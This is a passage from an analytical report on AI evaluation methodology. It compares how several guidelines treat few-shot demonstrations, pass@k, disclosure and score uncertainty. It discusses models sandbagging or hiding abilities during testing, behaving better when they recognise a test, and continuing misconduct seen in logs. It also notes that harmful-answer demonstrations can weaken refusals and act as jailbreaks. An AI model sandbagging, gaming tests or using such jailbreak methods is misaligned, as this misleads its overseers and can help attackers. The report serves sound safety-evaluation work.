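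The International Network's own document, from July 2026, is the newest of the detailed ones. The Network, whose members are nine countries and the EU, wrote it for outside evaluators, building on the NIST draft. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* presents the document as guidance.

Four of the documents are specific enough to compare directly. A dash means that the document has no rule on the topic, and the UK AISI row covers the published summary:

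| Document | Separate test data | Repeated attempts | Fine-tuning | Records and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | A development suite and a test suite | High variance between runs is a warning sign | At least basic training in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent | A report on failures, with a declaration about the result |
| UK AISI | No leakage between training and test data | Choosing the best of several answers is one technique | – | Positive and negative results, shared inside the institute |
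| STREAM | – | The number of runs and the uncertainty | – | Elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail", and results under other conditions |
| International Network | Three groups of questions with no overlap | Several trials per question | – | Every change to the prompt, and full logs |

None of the four has a specific rule on few-shot examples. UK AISI comes closest, with general advice to try every prompting technique that could improve performance. It reports that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

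### Separate questions for choosing the examples

The International Network gives the most detailed advice on test data. It recommends using two to five questions for early exploration, 70% to 80% of the questions for adjusting the prompt and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. Evaluators shouldn't look at the questions for the final score until they have finished making adjustments.

The same precaution stops an evaluator from overstating the result from the best of many demonstration sets. It also implies that demonstrations should come from the first two groups, because questions in the last group should be used only for the final score.

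On a small benchmark, the split leaves few questions for the final score. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 for exploration, 150 for adjusting the prompt and 46 for the final score. If the model answers about half correctly, the 95% margin of error is ±14 percentage points with 46 questions and ±7 with all 200. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute size of the first two groups usually matters more. An evaluator who plans to use randomly drawn examples without adjusting anything needs few tuning questions and can keep most of the 200 for the final score.

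Some benchmarks avoid the problem by supplying examples separately from the test questions. MMLU, for instance, takes its five examples per subject from a development set outside the main test set (Wolfe, *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*).

### Several attempts with one set or with several

A test can count a question as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds, a measure called *pass@k*. The International Network warns that the number of attempts affects the result and asks evaluators to document how they combine attempts. The guidance doesn't cover whether the examples should change between attempts, which can affect the result more than the number of attempts does.

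Suppose an evaluator has five demonstration sets for one hard task. With one of them the model succeeds half the time, and with the other four it always fails. If the evaluator picks a set at random and uses it for all ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(1 - 0.5^{10}\right) \approx 20\%$$

With two attempts for each set, it is 1 − 0.5² = 75%. Both results are "pass@10", so a report that gave only the number of attempts would hide the difference. The second figure is more relevant to misuse because an attacker whose first examples fail can try others.

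### When an example corrects a failure

METR sorts failures into three kinds, which can help evaluators decide what demonstrations are fair in a capability test. *Spurious* failures, such as formatting errors or refusals, have an easy fix that works for nearly all tasks. *Real* failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. *Tradeoffs* have an easy fix for one kind of task, but that fix may cause trouble on another.

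METR tells evaluators to fix spurious failures, even those that appear in the final test, or to count those runs as successes. For real failures, evaluators should do their best to fix them on the development suite and then accept any that remain in the test. They can treat a tradeoff as either kind of failure.

METR also treats a failure caused by missing knowledge as spurious if adding the same text to the prompt for every task would fix it, and as real if the model needs a hint specific to the task. By this rule, a single set of examples that shows how to call the tools is fair help on every task, while a worked solution chosen because it resembles the test problem is closer to a hint. The noughts and crosses transcript in the auditing game was clearly a hint, because it contained the winning moves.

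Many demonstration sets probably raise some scores and lower others. In the comparison of three small models on five tasks, worked examples raised seven scores and lowered eight. Under METR's guidelines, an evaluator could use examples only for the kinds of task where they had helped in the development suite.

METR has evaluators declare at the end that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. But an evaluator who never tried any examples, or never tried removing them, could truthfully declare this. METR suggests having another team try to beat the score afterwards, which would catch some of these omissions. It also suggests, but doesn't require, running the whole procedure on a password-locked model to check that the lock doesn't affect the final score. Since five examples unlocked one locked model and barely helped another, this check would be more informative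 with several kinds of lock.

### Uncertainty that the usual interval leaves out

The NIST draft covers variation in scores more fully than the older documents do. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, quotes and discusses several of the draft's practices. According to the draft, the random sampling of a model's answers and the choice of test questions both contribute to variation in scores, and their contributions add together. The draft also warns that factors such as the prompt's format can add variation that the statistical analysis doesn't cover.

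That warning should also cover demonstrations, which can outweigh both of the named sources. In the earlier invented example, including the variation between demonstration sets raised the margin of error from 3.7 points to 13. An evaluator could calculate the narrower interval correctly, mention prompt sensitivity in a sentence, and still leave readers far too confident in the score.

The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in a study of 14 models. They want NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement, along with deliberate changes to the wording, the data format and the surrounding software. Their recommendations don't include changing the demonstrations, although the same argument applies to demonstrations.

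In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST recommends generalised linear mixed models, which estimate several sources of variation together, and illustrates them with 22 language models on three benchmarks. A mixed model could include a term for the demonstration set if the evaluator ran more than one set.

### What laboratories have committed to disclose

The large developers promise disclosure in broad terms in their safety policies. McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasoning for deployment decisions. Anthropic promises to disclose key information about evaluation and deployment, without the sensitive details. Neither passage commits the company to publishing its demonstrations, or even to stating whether it used any.

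System cards have often left out basic details of method, according to earlier reviews that McCaslin and colleagues cite. Readers sometimes can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability, weak elicitation or active safeguards. That criticism dates from 2025, and some developers may have become more thorough since.

Changes to public benchmarks cause a related problem. For its report on o3, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. Readers can't infer what the new prompt looked like from the original benchmark. For instance, an example answered with a single letter would have been useless in the new version.

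Labels such as "three-shot", as in DeepSeek-R1's results table, help a little, but they give only the number of examples, which is one of the seven features that can change a score. STREAM would require more if developers read it broadly. Its call for sufficient detail on elicitation could include the examples, and a zero-shot run would count as one of the alternative conditions it asks for. But a developer could also decide that "few-shot prompting" was enough detail.

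### Little guidance for propensity tests

Demonstrations caused some of the largest changes in tests of refusal, cheating and misaligned answers, and the standards give the least guidance on these tests. The International Network explicitly excludes propensity evaluations and refusal testing, the Frontier Model Forum's report doesn't cover model alignment, and METR, UK AISI and STREAM all deal with capabilities. The NIST draft also focuses mainly on capabilities, but notes that many of its practices apply to other properties, such as robustness.

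Applying the rules for capability evaluations to safety evaluations would sometimes be a mistake. METR treats a refusal as a spurious failure that the evaluator should remove, which makes sense if the question is whether the model could do the task. In a refusal test, the same rule would remove the behaviour under study.

Other rules apply well to demonstrations. The International Network advises evaluators to match test conditions to conditions of use where they can, and to report any sign that the model recognised the test. It recommends using an average to describe typical behaviour and worst-case figures to assess risk. Someone evaluating refusal could follow all this advice, using realistic earlier turns for the average and searching deliberately for the worst case.

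### Bounding what people do and what inputs unlock

Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit, treats elicitation as a way to find an upper limit on how dangerous a model could be in a particular deployment. Redwood's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes between two sources of the worst case: a person trying to misuse the model, and ordinary inputs that happen to set off bad behaviour.

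*Human-bounding elicitation* estimates an upper limit on what a person could make the model do by prompting it, training it or building software around it. The evaluator's red team stands in for the attacker and has to be at least as capable. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber and outperform the lone terrorists they represent. They would not outperform the whole community working on open models, but if they keep testing, they can use whatever that community publishes.

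*Generalization-bounding elicitation* sets an upper bound on the dangerous behaviour that a model's normal inputs might unlock without anyone intending it. For example, a model might behave well throughout testing and then sabotage its work in deployment because the situation there is different. To do this, the evaluator replaces the untrusted model with a version that represents its worst plausible behaviour.

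The two purposes require different demonstrations. For the first, the examples should be as good as those an attacker could find or write. UK AISI notes that attackers differ in technical skill, expert knowledge and computing power. A test of a novice attacker might use worked solutions from public sources, while a test of an expert attacker should use solutions written by an expert. Both tests should also try examples in which harmful requests are answered, since these can make the model less likely to refuse.

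For the second purpose, the examples should resemble what the model might come across in its work. Suitable examples include a shared record in which a teammate's cheating was accepted, a half-finished transcript of sabotage, and a retrieved page of reckless advice. An expert's solution to a chemistry problem is unsuitable unless the model will receive such solutions in use.

If only a company's own trusted staff can use a coding agent, a red team that spends a month writing jailbreaks for it is testing for attackers who don't have access. The more relevant danger is that the agent reads a log of earlier misconduct and continues it. A public chatbot faces both dangers, so it needs to be tested with both jailbreaks and logs of misconduct as demonstrations.

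### Training demonstrations in the second kind of test

Generalization-bounding elicitation must also account for sandbagging, because a model that hides an ability during testing may use it later. Redwood's main remedy is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, which works only if the model sandbags on some of the training tasks.

In Redwood's example, an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to the test. If the model sandbags on *s* of the ten, the chance that none of those is in the training group is

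$$\frac{\binom{10-s}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}}$$

The chance that a model never receives a demonstration that contradicts its sandbagging is 50% if it sandbags on one task, 22% for two tasks and 8% for three. The 50% figure applies to a model that hides only its ability to collude with other models. Oak was a similar case because it underperformed only on hacking in the auditing game.

Making the training tasks more like the test creates the opposite problem, because the model may learn the skill from the demonstrations. Redwood gives the example of a model that behaves harmfully whenever the date 2024 appears. Even GPT-2, a model from 2019, could probably learn that rule from training, so success after training would prove little about what the model could do before it.

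Who writes the demonstrations also matters. Training an AI agent on human solutions could teach it to work in a way that suits it less, because agents can do better with methods that no person would use. On one set of research tasks, for example, agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did.

A capable sandbagger might also recognise that a person wrote the solution. It could then imitate human text during training and go back to sandbagging when it writes its own text. Redwood relays a suggestion to mix human passages into the model's own output at irregular points, so that the model can't predict which kind comes next. Experiments with planted assistant turns suggest that models only sometimes notice text they didn't write, but a model trying to sandbag would have more reason to look for it.

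### A proposed list of disclosures

None of these standards requires the list below. It is an inference from the earlier experiments, in which changing the writer, order, balance or role of the examples changed the results. The list applies to examples in a judge's prompt as well as those given to the tested model.

1. **Pool.** Where the examples came from, who or what wrote them, and how they differ from the test questions.
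2. **Selection rule.** How many examples each set contains, and whether the evaluator drew them at random, picked them by hand or searched for the best.
3. **Order.** The order used, or the rule for shuffling.
4. **Balance.** The share of each answer or behaviour.
5. **Role.** Whether the examples appear as earlier turns, quoted documents, tool outputs or a log, with the exact wording of any instruction that follows them.
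6. **Number of draws.** How many sets the evaluator ran, with the score for each one or at least the range.
7. **Zero-shot result.** The score on the same questions without examples.

The list doesn't take much space. An invented report on a refusal test might read:

> The pool held 400 requests, none from the test, each with one answer and one refusal. For each set, we drew eight requests at random, used the answer for four and the refusal for four, and shuffled them. These examples appeared as earlier chat turns, with no added instruction. Across ten sets, the model refused 81% of harmful requests on average, with a range of 70% to 89%, compared with 92% when it saw no examples.

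Evaluators will already have most of this information if they follow the International Network's advice to keep full logs and record every prompt template. The extra work comes from running more than one set of demonstrations, and dividing the questions among the sets can avoid much of it. The Network does not say which practices an evaluator with few resources should put first. The zero-shot result and a few draws of demonstrations seem the best place to start, because they show whether the other details about demonstrations matter for the model being tested.

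### Published examples, later tests and misuse

One objection to publishing demonstrations is that they can end up in training data and distort later tests. This concern has influenced policy, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that withholds test data from models until they are tested.

Publishing demonstrations is less risky than publishing test questions, since a model that has memorised the demonstrations hasn't memorised the answers to the test. But a model could still learn a solution method from a published trajectory and reuse it on similar tasks. It could also learn that a certain block of examples means a test is under way, which is worse for a propensity test because the model might then behave unusually well.

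An evaluator can reduce both risks by publishing a few sample demonstrations and the rule for drawing the rest, and by leaving the published samples out of future tests. New demonstrations drawn from a private pool would then be hard for a model to recognise by their content, although it could still learn their layout.

The risk of misuse is a stronger reason to keep demonstrations secret. In a refusal test, the demonstrations may contain full answers to dangerous requests, and a long enough series of them may work as a jailbreak. A worked solution in a biology test could help an attacker even without a model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and publishing a statement from that party.

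This arrangement suits demonstrations well because most items on the list don't reveal their content. The evaluator can usually publish the number, order, balance and role of the examples while keeping their text private. The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the examples, a short code that anyone with the file can recompute, so that the third party can later confirm that nobody has replaced them. An evaluator who searched for the most effective jailbreak might also have to withhold the order and number of examples that worked best.

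### The case for one fixed set

Besides making models easier to compare, fixed examples prevent some kinds of manipulation. A developer who can choose new examples for each model could pick a set with many harmless exchanges and report a higher refusal rate. Developers can't do this if every laboratory has to use the same published set.

In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a *relative capability assessment*, a developer may judge a new model safe enough partly because it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe. The comparison makes sense only if both models had an equal chance to do well, and the Forum's report lists consistent prompting among the ways to make it more accurate. The report also recommends testing several wordings of a question so that the result doesn't depend on one.

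But the same prompt doesn't always give two models an equal chance. These invented biology scores show what can go wrong:

| Model | Five standard examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, judged safe | 62% | 55% |
| New model | 58% | 71% |

With the standard examples, the new model scores 4 points lower than the old one and looks safe to release. When each model's better score is used, the new model is 9 points ahead. Losses of this size have occurred in practice, for example in Ministral's mathematics scores. Since examples helped older models more reliably than they help recent ones, a prompt designed for the older generation will tend to make newer models look safer than they are.

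The International Network separates the scoring of answers from how the evaluator obtains them. Scoring should always be the same for every model. The prompt should also be the same if the aim is to compare models on that prompt. But an evaluator who wants to know what each model can do should adapt the prompt to each one, because a prompt that suits a model poorly gives little information about its abilities.

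Developers can also exploit a fixed set of examples. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model and overfitted to particular benchmarks. A developer who knows the five examples in advance can choose the variant that happens to score best with them, or worst if the test measures a dangerous capability.

Fixing the rule for choosing examples, instead of the examples themselves, keeps most of the advantages of a fixed set. Laboratories could agree on a pool of examples, the balance within each set and the number of sets to draw, and a third party could choose the random seed after the developer has submitted its model. Every model would then be tested with the same sets, and also without examples. For dangerous capabilities, each developer would add the best prompt it could find within an agreed budget. Scores on the shared sets would show how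 the models compare under equal conditions, and a release decision could use the highest score that was reproduced on new questions.
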